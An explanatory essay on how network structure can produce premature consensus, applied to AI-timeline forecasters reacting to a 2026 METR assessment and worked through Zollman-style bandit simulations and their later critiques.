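# Network connectivity and premature consensus in AI timeline communities

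## AI timeline forecasts and the worry about a shared mistake

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution over dates, of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers and forecasters publish timelines on blogs, forums and prediction sites, and other people plan their research, careers and political campaigns around them. Here, "the timeline community" means everyone who publishes, discusses or acts on AI timelines. Many members read one another's work, and many read the same few reports. If one of those reports is misleading, nearly all of them may shift their timelines in the wrong direction, and each will then find that the others agree.

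*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) is an early statement of the worry. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quote a timeline had worked one out themselves, and that the rest were treating each other's views as independent evidence when all the knowledge in circulation might come from the same ten or so people. People would then be overconfident in their forecasts, and circles of friends would converge on similar dates for no good reason. Clarke had no data for this at the time.

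A case from late 2026 gives the suspicion some support. It began on 5 November, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Scripps News reported the estimate to a general audience the same day in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

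Forecasts changed within the week. On 9 November, Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people had shortened their timelines because of METR's work (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new forecasts a day later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had until then given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters drew on many sources but named METR's assessment as the biggest.

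It was reasonable to take METR seriously, since its staff had seen evidence that almost no other outsider had. But readers could not retrace its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when one includes models from other companies. Some commentary that seemed to support the estimate also relied on METR's own material. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) recalls that two explainers, one by Tadepalli and one by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, used a figure from informal polls in which Anthropic staff clicked emoji to report how much faster AI made them. METR had treated those polls as very loose evidence. Because both explainers took the figure from the same polls, neither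 independently confirmed the other on this point.

Tadepalli reconsidered and argued by 22 November that people were updating too quickly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the move towards shorter timelines was in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting, and he still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below one half. The community had not agreed on a date, but a striking amount of its debate was about how to read a single document.

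Forecasters could also share the mistake of expecting AI to advance too slowly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The general public does not follow AI timeline forums, so people can evidently make the same error without having read the same reports. A shared error is therefore weak evidence that connections between forecasters caused it.

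### What the forecasts are about

Two people who forecast different years may not disagree, because they may have different milestones in mind. The AI Futures Project forecasts several. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. By Lifland and colleagues' definition, a Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The most demanding of these milestones is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

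Forecast dates can differ widely between these milestones, and between colleagues forecasting the same one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030, though the two work on the same forecasting model. In November the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, but its members' probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

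The choice of milestone also determines which evidence is relevant. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings are evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, but not about what happens afterward. People with long timelines often accept that AI research may soon be automated but expect progress to stall then, for instance because data from other fields is slow to collect. METR's findings shouldn't change their minds about the stall. A forecaster who applies METR's number directly to the harder milestone is making an extra assumption, and if the whole community does this, everyone shares that assumption.

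Forecasts also depend on conditions. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and some of its members had been assuming that nobody would. The group then agreed to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The date quoted also depends on which point in the distribution is used. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI surpasses humans in 2027. That was the forecasters' mode, or single most likely year, and their medians (the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not) were somewhat later. Timelines tend to have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median past the mode. A reader who remembers only "2027" will therefore think the forecast was more definite than it was.

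These details matter because people act on the dates. One commenter under Clarke's post observed that some people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, ask about timelines to decide what to work on next. Others want to know whether they should switch to AI from whatever else they are doing. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to call for a pause in frontier AI development. Mowshowitz warns that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on something decisive happening in 2027. A community that had wrongly agreed on one date would struggle to make plans that avoid both problems.

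### Credence and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by the end of 2028 thinks it four times as likely that none will. In odds, that is 1:4. Bayes' rule fixes how a credence should change when evidence comes in, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In an invented example, our forecaster reads a report that was three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4 and the credence from 0.2 to 3/7, or about 0.43.

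Now two friends say they also think the claim is more likely than they did before. If each found a separate piece of evidence of the same strength, the forecaster should multiply the odds by three twice more, which gives odds of 27:4 and a credence of about 0.87. But if both friends read the same report, their opinions add only the slight evidence that neither spotted an error in it, and the right credence is still about 0.43. A forecaster who cannot tell these situations apart may end up twice as confident as they should be. And if the report was worthless, its proper likelihood ratio was 1, and all three should have kept their original credences.

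Asking people for their reasons helps only partly. Another commenter under Clarke's post noted that technical arguments have usually been heavily filtered by the time you hear them. Someone who tells you why AI is near may have left out the counterarguments. Strictly, then, the likelihood ratio should compare how likely you were to *hear* the argument if the claim were true with how likely you were to hear it if the claim were false. In a forum where arguments for one side spread more easily, that ratio can be close to 1 even for an argument that sounds excellent.

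### People and links

Network epistemology is the study of how the structure of social networks affects belief. It represents a community as a set of people and the links between them. A link between two people means that each sees what the other reports. Network density is the share of all possible links that exist. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so a group of ten has 45 possible links.

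Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* illustrates several network shapes. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results, so ten people have all 45 possible links and the density is 1. In a cycle, or ring, each person sees only two neighbours, so ten people have ten links and a density of about 0.22. For a hundred people in a cycle, the density falls to about 0.02. In a star, one member is linked to all the others, who have no links to each other. The member in the middle is a hub, meaning a person or report that nearly everyone in the network sees.

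A ten-member star network is sparser than a ten-member cycle, with nine links instead of ten. But a mistake at the star's hub reaches everyone in one step, while a mistake by one member of the cycle takes five. Low density therefore doesn't prevent a mistake from spreading quickly if all the links lead to the same member. A widely read report is a lopsided hub, since thousands of people may read it while its authors hear back from a few dozen. Calling the timeline community "highly connected" may mean that its members talk to one another a great deal or that they all read the same things, and the two could have different effects.

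What the group is trying to learn also matters. In some of the models that Zollman surveys, people pool information they already have. In others, they must look for more, and their beliefs affect where they look. Zollman finds no general answer to whether more connections help or harm a group's beliefs.

### Premature consensus

Premature consensus is agreement reached before the evidence people have, or could easily get, justifies it. Suppose a hundred forecasters settle on 2028 after reading one company's figures, when three other companies would have given comparable figures to anyone who asked. Their consensus is premature even if 2028 turns out to be right, because the evidence they had when they agreed did not justify it.

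Agreement is not in itself a sign of trouble. Astronomers agree to the minute on when the next solar eclipse will begin. They all use much the same data and equations, but centuries of successful predictions support both, and adding dissenters would not improve astronomy. If timeline forecasters converge because the evidence has become strong, their agreement is healthy too, though from the outside it may look exactly like agreement produced by a shared mistake.

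A consensus can prove false without having been premature. Suppose doctors run a large and careful trial, find that a new drug works better than the old one, and adopt it. Years later they learn that, by chance, the healthier patients had been assigned to the new drug. The doctors were wrong, but they had done what they reasonably could, and another trial of that size would have been expensive. Similarly, an event that a forecaster gives a 10% chance will sometimes happen. A single surprise therefore cannot show that the timeline community agreed too soon, even if it surprised everyone in it.

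Lock-in occurs when a consensus, once formed, persists because nobody produces or heeds evidence that could overturn it. If the doctors in a hospital give up a treatment after three patients do badly on it, they will never try it on a fourth and find out that the three were unlucky. Their premature consensus is then locked in. If one doctor had kept prescribing the treatment and colleagues had looked at the results, the consensus might have lasted only a month. A well-founded consensus can also lock in if people stop checking it and the world changes.

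In 2007 Zollman showed by simulation that scientists who see all of one another's results can settle on a wrong answer more often than scientists who each see only a few. Connections might do harm because a doctor who would otherwise have kept testing an unpopular treatment may give it up after seeing everyone else's results. For AI timelines, this raises the questions of when more connection makes a group less reliable and whether the timeline community is such a group. The second can only be answered by analogy, because Zollman's simulated scientists can repeat their trials as often as they like, while the forecasters are arguing about something that will happen once.

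## Zollman's model of scientists who share results

The model behind Zollman's result comes from economics. Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, asked how people choose between options of unknown value when they can see how those options turn out for their neighbours. Farmers face this choice when deciding whether to plant a new crop, as do doctors when deciding whether to prescribe a new drug. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, used the model to represent a community of scientists and simulated it on a computer.

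### Choosing between two treatments

The scientists face a bandit problem, in which they repeatedly choose between options with uncertain payoffs and learn about an option only when someone tries it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler with two machines wants to play the one that pays better, but can only find out which by playing them.

The researchers in Zollman's model choose between an old treatment and a new one. Doctors have used the old treatment for so long that everyone knows how often it works, so nobody learns which is better by using it again. According to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017), which reports a later rerun of the simulations, the old treatment works half the time, and the researchers know that the new one works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time.

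Each researcher starts with a credence that the new treatment is better. In every round, researchers with a credence above 0.5 use the new treatment and the rest use the old one. Each then uses Bayes' rule to update her credence on her own results and those of her neighbours, the researchers she is linked to. A researcher who uses the old treatment can change her mind only if a neighbour is using the new one.

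With success rates this close, the evidence is weak. Each success with the new treatment multiplies the odds that it is better by 501/499, or about 1.004, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Suppose the treatment really is better and a researcher gives it to 1,000 patients. She will see fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. A competent and honest trial therefore points the wrong way almost as often as the right way. (Bala and Goyal's people get a single outcome per round. As O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, note, Zollman added the possibility of several trials per round.)

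The model's researchers are less clever than real ones in two respects. They never use a treatment they think is worse just to learn more about it, and they learn only from their neighbours' results, not from their neighbours' choices. If a colleague abruptly drops the new treatment, she has probably seen bad results from someone further away, but the model's researchers don't infer this. Bala and Goyal explain in *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), an earlier version of their paper, that they made these simplifications to keep the mathematics manageable. Zollman later gave another reason for the first simplification. Everyone benefits when somebody tests a doubtful treatment, but only the tester has to give up the treatment she thinks is better, so selfish researchers would each leave the testing to someone else.

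A run of the simulation ends when every researcher is using the old treatment or when every researcher has a credence above 0.9999 that the new treatment is better. In the first case, nobody produces evidence about the new treatment, so no credence can ever change again. In the second, an unlikely series of failures could still lead the group back to the old treatment. But if the new treatment really is better, a researcher's credence of 0.9999 has at most about a one in 10,000 chance of ever falling to 0.5, so Zollman ignored the possibility.

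### Four researchers and two unlucky trials

Zollman introduces the model with an example small enough to work by hand. Four researchers, A, B, C and D, have different credences that a new treatment is better than the old one. C and D think it probably is, so they try it. The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four then meet and share what they found.

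| Researcher | Credence before | Treatment used | Credence after both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.180 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.299 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.316 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.463 |

D's credence of 0.66 corresponds to odds of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. Each result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, so the two together multiply the odds by 4/9. This lowers the odds to about 0.86 and D's credence to 0.463. All four researchers are now below 0.5, so none of them will use the new treatment again, even though it is the better option. If the new treatment is better, the chance that both trials go against it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

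If D had seen only her own result, her odds would have fallen to 1.94 × 2/3, or about 1.29, and her credence to about 0.564. (Zollman's preprint gives 0.5621, which seems to be a small error and doesn't affect the argument.) D would have tried the new treatment again and might have discovered that the first results were bad luck. C would have stopped trying it either way, since C's own result is enough to lower C's credence to 0.41.

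To extend Zollman's example, suppose each trial of the new treatment is encouraging with probability 0.6 and discouraging with probability 0.4. The chance that the discouraging results are ever one ahead of the encouraging ones is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and the chance that they are ever two ahead is the square of that, 4/9. C gives up when they are one ahead and D when they are two ahead. If all four researchers share their results, they all see the same tally, and the group abandons the treatment with probability 4/9, or about 0.44. If C and D each see only their own results, the group abandons it only if both reach their limits separately, which has probability 2/3 × 4/9, or about 0.30.

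If the scientists were completely isolated, though, A and B would never hear about the new treatment's successes and would use the old one for the rest of their careers. The group does best with a few links, so that unlucky results spread slowly but good results eventually reach everyone.

None of the researchers in the example reasons badly. D is right to lower her credence when she hears about C's trial, and someone who had to bet on the treatment that evening would want to know both results. The harm comes later, because D stops testing the new treatment. If evidence about the new treatment kept arriving regardless of what anyone believed, or if using the old treatment also taught researchers about the new one, further evidence would soon outweigh the two unlucky results. Zollman acknowledges both points, which limit where the model applies.

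### The royal family

Bala and Goyal had already shown that extra links can make a group worse off. In their example, infinitely many people stand in a line, and each sees the results of the people on either side. Everyone also sees the results of the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the royal family. People choose between a familiar option that works half the time and a new one that is in fact better. Everyone starts out mildly in favour of the new option, so the whole population tries it in the first round.

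Suppose the new option succeeds with probability 0.6 if it is the better one and 0.4 if it is the worse one. If it is better, all five royals still fail in the first round with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%. When that happens, everyone sees five failures. An ordinary person sees at most three successes, one of their own and one from each neighbour, so failures outnumber successes by at least two. This multiplies the odds that the new option is better by 4/9 or less, which lowers any credence below about 0.69 to less than 0.5. If everybody started between 0.5 and 0.69, everybody switches to the familiar option in round two and stays there.

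Meanwhile, 60% of an infinite population has just succeeded with the new option. The evidence in its favour is overwhelming, but it is scattered along the line, so each person sees only a tiny piece of it, while everyone sees the five failures.

Without the royal family, the population finds the better option with certainty. Bala and Goyal's proof relies on people whose neighbourhoods don't overlap, so that one person's bad luck is independent of another's. Each such person has some chance, λ, of never having enough bad luck to abandon the new option. The chance that all *k* of them abandon it is therefore at most (1 − λ)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. If even one of them persists, that person's neighbours see the good results accumulate and switch, then their neighbours do, until everyone has switched. Adding the royal family makes all the neighbourhoods overlap, so the argument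 no longer works.

Forward-looking people can have the same problem. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) added a royal family to a model in which people act strategically, and found that the population can still fail to learn the truth if there is a limit to how strong anyone's private evidence can be.

The implications of this for a real community aren't obvious. Any finite group has some chance of failing, with or without a royal family, because everyone in it may be unlucky at once. The royal family also adds links and gives a few people far more influence than the rest, and either change could cause the harm.

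### What the simulations found

Zollman designed his simulations to separate these explanations. In groups of up to about ten, he compared the cycle and the complete network with the wheel, which is a cycle with one member who is also linked to everyone else. In every run, the new treatment was better and the researchers' starting credences were random numbers between 0 and 1. Zollman ran each network 10,000 times at each size and counted how often the group settled on the new treatment.

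The cycle did better than the wheel at every size, and the wheel did better than the complete network. This suggests that the wheel did worse than the cycle because it has more links, not because one member has too much influence. If unequal influence were the cause, the complete network should have done better than the wheel, because all its members have equal influence.

Three networks is a small sample, and these are unusually regular, so Zollman also tested every connected network with three to six members, again with 10,000 runs each. There are 112 such networks with six members. Among these, density predicted success better than any other common measure of network shape, and denser networks did worse. The only other measure that improved the prediction was clustering, which is how often a researcher's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. More clustering also went with less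 success. Inequality in the number of links had no correlation with success.

That last finding is only partly reassuring about hubs. In a group of six, the best-connected member runs no more trials than anyone else and can see what the others find. Zollman didn't simulate a hub that produced most of the group's evidence, or one that everyone read but that read nobody.

Individual runs show how sparse networks avoid mistakes. Zollman compared 100 runs of the complete six-member network with 100 runs of the most reliable one, which is sparse. When trials of the new treatment went worse than expected, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in the complete network as in the sparse one. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. In the sparse network, a string of bad results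 convinces only the researchers connected to whoever got them, and the others keep testing.

Sparse networks also delay the spread of good results, so they are slow. Of the five most reliable six-member networks, four had so few links that cutting any one of them would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks were complete or nearly complete. The difference in speed increases with size, because larger complete networks reach the truth sooner, as more trials inform every credence, while larger cycles take longer.

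The gains in reliability were modest. All the six-member networks found the better treatment in 80% to 90% of runs, but their average time ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Zollman warns against taking the percentages literally, since they depend on how much better the new treatment is. He reported that the order of the cycle, wheel and complete network stayed the same at every setting he tried. Rosenstock and colleagues later explored a wider range of settings and found that sparse networks have a noticeable advantage in only a small part of it.

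The simulations also measure only one kind of mistake, abandoning a new treatment that is better. If the new treatment is worse, every network ends up with the old one, and the links affect only how soon. A sparse group would therefore keep giving patients an inferior treatment for longer. Someone choosing a network without knowing which treatment is better has to weigh that delay against the chance of losing a good treatment forever. Zollman does not say which matters more, because it depends on how long the group can wait. A team responding to an epidemic might reasonably accept a higher risk of error than one studying a chronic disease.

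Zollman saw the result as contributing to an older debate about how to stop scientists from all working on the same theory. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens had argued that the rewards of science already help. A scientist may work on a theory she considers unlikely because she would get more of the credit if it turned out to be right. An awkward consequence is that science goes well when some people pursue ideas they don't believe. In Zollman's model, everyone works on what they think is best, but they spread out because they have seen different evidence.

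### Three assumptions

Zollman names three assumptions that might worry a reader. One is that researchers learn from payoffs, which could suggest that scientists work for rewards. He thinks this assumption is harmless because the payoffs represent experimental results, and in the model a researcher who wants the highest payoff will pursue the theory she thinks is most likely to be true. A researcher who cares only about truth would therefore make the same choices as one who cares only about what works.

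Zollman is less comfortable with the other two assumptions. One option in the model has a value everyone knows, and scientists learn nothing new by choosing it. The other, uncertain option has only a few possible values, and everyone knows what they are. His main reply is that he found similar results in another model without these assumptions, which he had no space to present. He adds that some real choices fit them. The philosopher Larry Laudan described scientists as choosing the theory they expect to solve the most problems. They know roughly what to expect of a theory they have worked with for decades, but can judge a new one only by trying it. Bala and Goyal's farmers similarly know the yield of their usual crop but not that of the new seed.

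These examples show that the model applies to some cases, but not that it applies to most of science, let alone to AI timelines. The assumption about the uninformative option matters because it makes a mistake permanent. If the researchers were also unsure about the old treatment, they might be disappointed by it and go back to the new one.

### Transient diversity

In 2010 Zollman published a model without those two assumptions. He began with a historical case, the search for the cause of peptic ulcers. From 1875 some scientists suspected bacteria, and others soon blamed stomach acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it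 in a human stomach in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for discovering that it is the main cause of ulcers.

On Zollman's reading, Palmer did a careful study and other scientists responded to it sensibly, yet the field lost decades because so many of them read and believed it. Philosophers have since disputed whether the study was that decisive, so the case is better as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence that it happens.

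In the new model, both treatments are uncertain, and a researcher can learn about either one by using it. She no longer has a single credence. For each treatment she has a range of possible success rates, some of which she considers more likely than others. Zollman represents this by a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Roughly speaking, the researcher believes as if she had already seen α successes and β failures. Her best estimate of the success rate is

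α / (α + β)

and after *s* successes in *n* new trials it becomes

(α + *s*) / (α + β + *n*).

The larger α and β are, the more stubborn a researcher is. Suppose two researchers both think a treatment works half the time, but α and β both equal 4 for the first and 50 for the second. After both see eight successes in 12 trials, the first puts the success rate at 0.60 and the second at 0.52.

Mistakes can still become permanent, even though both treatments are now informative. Suppose a researcher thinks one treatment works 25% of the time and another works 75% of the time. She is right about the second, but the first actually works 80% of the time. She uses the second treatment, and because it works as well as she expected, she has no reason to try the first. Her results can't correct her mistake about the first treatment, because they are only about the second.

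Zollman first gave his researchers weak opinions, with α and β between 0 and 4. In each round, every researcher ran 1,000 trials of the treatment they preferred, so the results of a single round outweighed their initial beliefs. One treatment worked 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether every member of the group was using the better one. The cycle again did best and the complete network worst. Among networks of up to six members, denser ones were again less reliable on average, so the 2007 result did not depend on having an option that gave no information.

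He then made researchers in groups of seven more stubborn by raising the upper limit on α and β. With a limit of 1,000, the ranking of the networks stayed much the same. At around 3,000, all three did about equally well. Above that, the ranking reversed, and when the researchers had very strong opinions, the complete network did by far the best.

The reversal happens because the initial opinions are strong relative to the evidence. If α and β can be anything up to 7,000, they add up to 7,000 on average, so a typical researcher gives her initial opinion of a treatment as much weight as seven rounds of her own trials. One unlucky round will not make her abandon it, and she goes on testing even when she sees others' poor results. The complete network therefore no longer gives up on a treatment too early, and it still gathers evidence quickly. In the ulcer case, a few more researchers who stubbornly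 believed that bacteria were the cause might have helped as much as having fewer people read Palmer.

Combining the two remedies is a mistake. Stubborn researchers who see only two neighbours get too little evidence to change their minds, and many of the simulated cycles were still divided after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counted those as failures because a group that is still divided has not learned which treatment is better. Diversity of opinion had been useful only because it kept both treatments under test long enough to compare them, so Zollman concluded that a group needs *transient diversity*, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for that comparison and then ends.

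How long a group needs to keep disagreeing depends on the problem, and the group usually can't tell in advance. A researcher who sticks with an unpopular treatment looks the same whether she is saving the group from a mistake or slowing it down. Zollman has since listed other ways to prolong disagreement, such as having researchers ignore parts of their community or give too much weight to evidence that suits them. All of them delay agreement on the right answer as well as the wrong one, and some can split a community into camps that stop learning from each other.

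## Later simulations that limit the effect

Zollman's published results came from treatments that were almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues reran his 2007 model over a much wider range of settings. They defined the "Zollman effect" as how much more often a cycle finds the better treatment than a complete network of the same size. They varied the new treatment's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials per researcher per round from 1 to 6,000 (10,000 in one series), and the group size from 4 to 100. They ran each combination they tested at least 10,000 times.

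### Why the effect fades as the problem gets easier

With ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials a round, the shape of the network changes the group's chance of success by less than 2 percentage points when the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 51%. If the new treatment works at least 52.5% of the time, the shape of the network has no effect on whether the group succeeds.

The explanation lies in how often an honest trial misleads. Suppose a treatment works with probability *p* and a researcher gives it to *n* patients. The number of successes averages *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Her batch points the wrong way if fewer than half the patients recover. By the normal approximation, the chance of this is

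Φ( −(*p* − 0.5)√*n* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For batches of 1,000, the formula gives the following.

| Success rate of the new treatment | Chance that a batch points the wrong way | Effect of an average batch on the odds that the treatment is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 47% | Multiplies them by 1.008 |
| 0.51 | 26% | Multiplies them by 2.2 |
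| 0.525 | 6% | Multiplies them by about 150 |

(The first figure is slightly above the exact 46% because the approximation in effect counts half of the ties as misleading.)

When the new treatment's success rate is 0.525, one researcher's unlucky results have little effect in a complete network, because her colleagues' results outweigh them. If five of the ten researchers are testing the new treatment, the chance that their 5,000 results together make it look worse than the old one is about 1 in 5,000. At a success rate of 0.501, that chance is 44%, so a connected group keeps seeing discouraging results and has many opportunities to abandon the new treatment.

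Smaller batches bring the effect back. With the success rate fixed at 0.51, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the cycle's advantage grew as they reduced the number of trials per round. According to the formula, ten trials of a treatment that works 51% of the time are as likely to mislead as 1,000 trials of one that works 50.1% of the time. Batch size doesn't change how informative each patient is, and the group needs about the same amount of data in total. But researchers who get their data in small batches reconsider more often, so they are more likely to do so when the results so far are misleading, and to give up on the treatment.

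The effect is also strongest in small groups. A rough calculation shows how a complete network improves with size. Everyone in it sees the same results, so the group gives up on the new treatment only when its most confident member does. If she starts with odds of 10:1 in its favour, she gives up only if the accumulated evidence at some point favours the wrong answer by ten to one. When the new treatment really is better, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 10, and close to that if the evidence arrives in small steps. Averaged over random starting credences, the chance that a group of *N* researchers fails is about 1/(*N* − 1), which is 20% for six researchers, 11% for ten and 1% for a hundred. The figure for six means an 80% success rate, at the bottom of the 80% to 90% range that Zollman reported for six-member networks.

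For a hundred researchers and a success rate of 0.501, Rosenstock and colleagues' complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs, which is also close to the calculation. They attribute the improvement to the extra data that a larger group collects each round. The calculation suggests that the range of starting opinions may matter more, since a group of a hundred nearly always includes someone confident enough to keep testing through a run of bad luck. The cycle of a hundred succeeded every time, but it took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete network took 20. Less than one percentage point of reliability therefore cost about a hundred times as much waiting. (Size here means the number of people who can run trials. Members who only read the results would bring in no new data.)

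Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer links improve accuracy only when inquiry is difficult because the group is small, collects little data at a time, or is comparing options of nearly equal merit. Otherwise, fewer links just slow learning. The effect never reversed in their simulations of this model, so the cycle network may always be more accurate by an amount too small for them to detect. Zollman's claim that the order of the networks stays the same could then be true but make no practical difference over most of the parameter range.

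### What a simulated possibility is worth

Some models are only meant to show that something can happen. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that words cannot get their meanings by convention unless people already have linguistic conventions. Brian Skyrms answered him with models in which meaning emerges from simple learning and evolution. Even an artificial example was enough for this purpose, as long as it worked.

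Philosophers have cited Zollman's model as a reason to think that real scientists might do better with less communication. Rosenstock and colleagues call this "how-potentially" modelling, which means using a model to identify something that might occur in real communities and deserves a closer look. They think a closer look is most worthwhile if the result survives changes to the model, or if there is good reason to believe that real communities meet its conditions. Because the Zollman effect disappears under many changes, and nobody knows which communities correspond to which settings of the model, they are somewhat less confident that the effect is important.

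An effect that occurs in only a small part of a simulation's settings may still apply to many of the questions that people argue about. People soon answer easy questions and stop debating them, so the questions still open are disproportionately hard.

Frey and Šešelja are more severe in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*. They borrow Pfleiderer's caricature of a drinking model that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and job loss, and so implies that people should drink alcohol during all their waking hours. The model describes a possibility, but we learn nothing about alcohol from it. Frey and Šešelja think that models like Zollman's can suggest ideas but cannot explain real science until someone has varied both their settings and their simplifying assumptions. They present Rosenstock and colleagues as defending Zollman's model because it shows a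 bare possibility. That is a little unfair, because Rosenstock and colleagues had said that a bare possibility was not enough.

Even where the effect is real, Rosenstock and colleagues think that ignoring good data is a poor remedy. The effect occurs when data are scarce, so cutting links would deprive researchers of evidence when they have the least. A community could instead keep sharing all results while either including more members who are stubborn or like to explore, or requiring more data before it accepts or rejects a theory.

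### Researchers who explore

*Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman 2016) simulates eight researchers choosing between two options. Each researcher usually picks the option with the better average record so far, but with probability ε she explores by trying the other one. One option always yields 0. The other yields 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 9, so a researcher can easily see it yield less than 0.

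When researchers rarely test an option they think is inferior (small ε), those in a cycle earn more on average than those in a complete network. As ε rises, researchers in the complete network eventually earn more, because discouraging results no longer stop them from gathering evidence about that option, and extra links just give everyone more evidence.

Rosenstock and colleagues also reran this model with ε at 0.05, where the cycle does better, and at 0.35, where the complete network does. Both advantages shrank when they raised the risky option's average payoff from 1 towards 4, or cut its standard deviation from 9 to 3. The simulated researchers ran 50 trials at a time. At the original payoffs, the average of 50 trials falls below zero about 22% of the time, while with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 it practically never does. They tried far fewer settings than in the main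 study and ran each only 100 times, so this finding is less secure.

A community might therefore share everything and still avoid premature consensus if enough people keep exploring. But exploring puts the explorer at a disadvantage while benefiting everyone else. Kummerfeld and Zollman argue that one can't assume scientists do best when left alone, and that actively encouraging unpopular, risky research would sometimes improve results.

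### Searching among many hypotheses

A doctor who combines radiation with chemotherapy has hundreds of possible doses to choose from, rather than two. In 2009, Grim's *Threshold Phenomena in Epistemic Networks* simulated this kind of problem as a landscape. Each point along a line is a hypothesis, and the height of the landscape at that point shows how well the hypothesis works. Fifty researchers start at random points and can see how well their network neighbours' hypotheses are doing. In each of 100 steps, a researcher who sees a better hypothesis than her own has a 50% chance of moving towards it. If she moves, she goes halfway, give or take up to four points, so she may land on a hypothesis nobody has tried.

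On two of the landscapes, which had smooth slopes up to their peaks, all seven networks found the highest point in all 100 runs, and the complete network was the fastest. In the third landscape, the best hypothesis was on a narrow spike, with broader, lower hills elsewhere. The ring found the spike in 66 of 100 runs, and the complete network in 32. That 34-point gap is unlikely to be chance, although with so few runs a gap of ten points between two networks easily could be.

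Having few links did not by itself protect a group. One of Grim's networks was a star, which has one link fewer than the ring, yet the group found the spike in only 37 runs. A hub can apparently do most of the harm that a complete network does, because whenever the central researcher adopts a promising hypothesis, everyone else can see it and may abandon what they were investigating.

The simulated researchers in Grim's model also fail for a different reason from those in Zollman's. Each hypothesis always performs exactly as well as its height indicates, so nobody gets unlucky results. The group fails when everyone gathers around the best hypothesis anyone has tried so far, and larger samples would not prevent that. Premature consensus therefore doesn't require noisy data. Like Zollman's effect, though, Grim's appears only when the problem is hard.

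### Researchers who hesitate and argue

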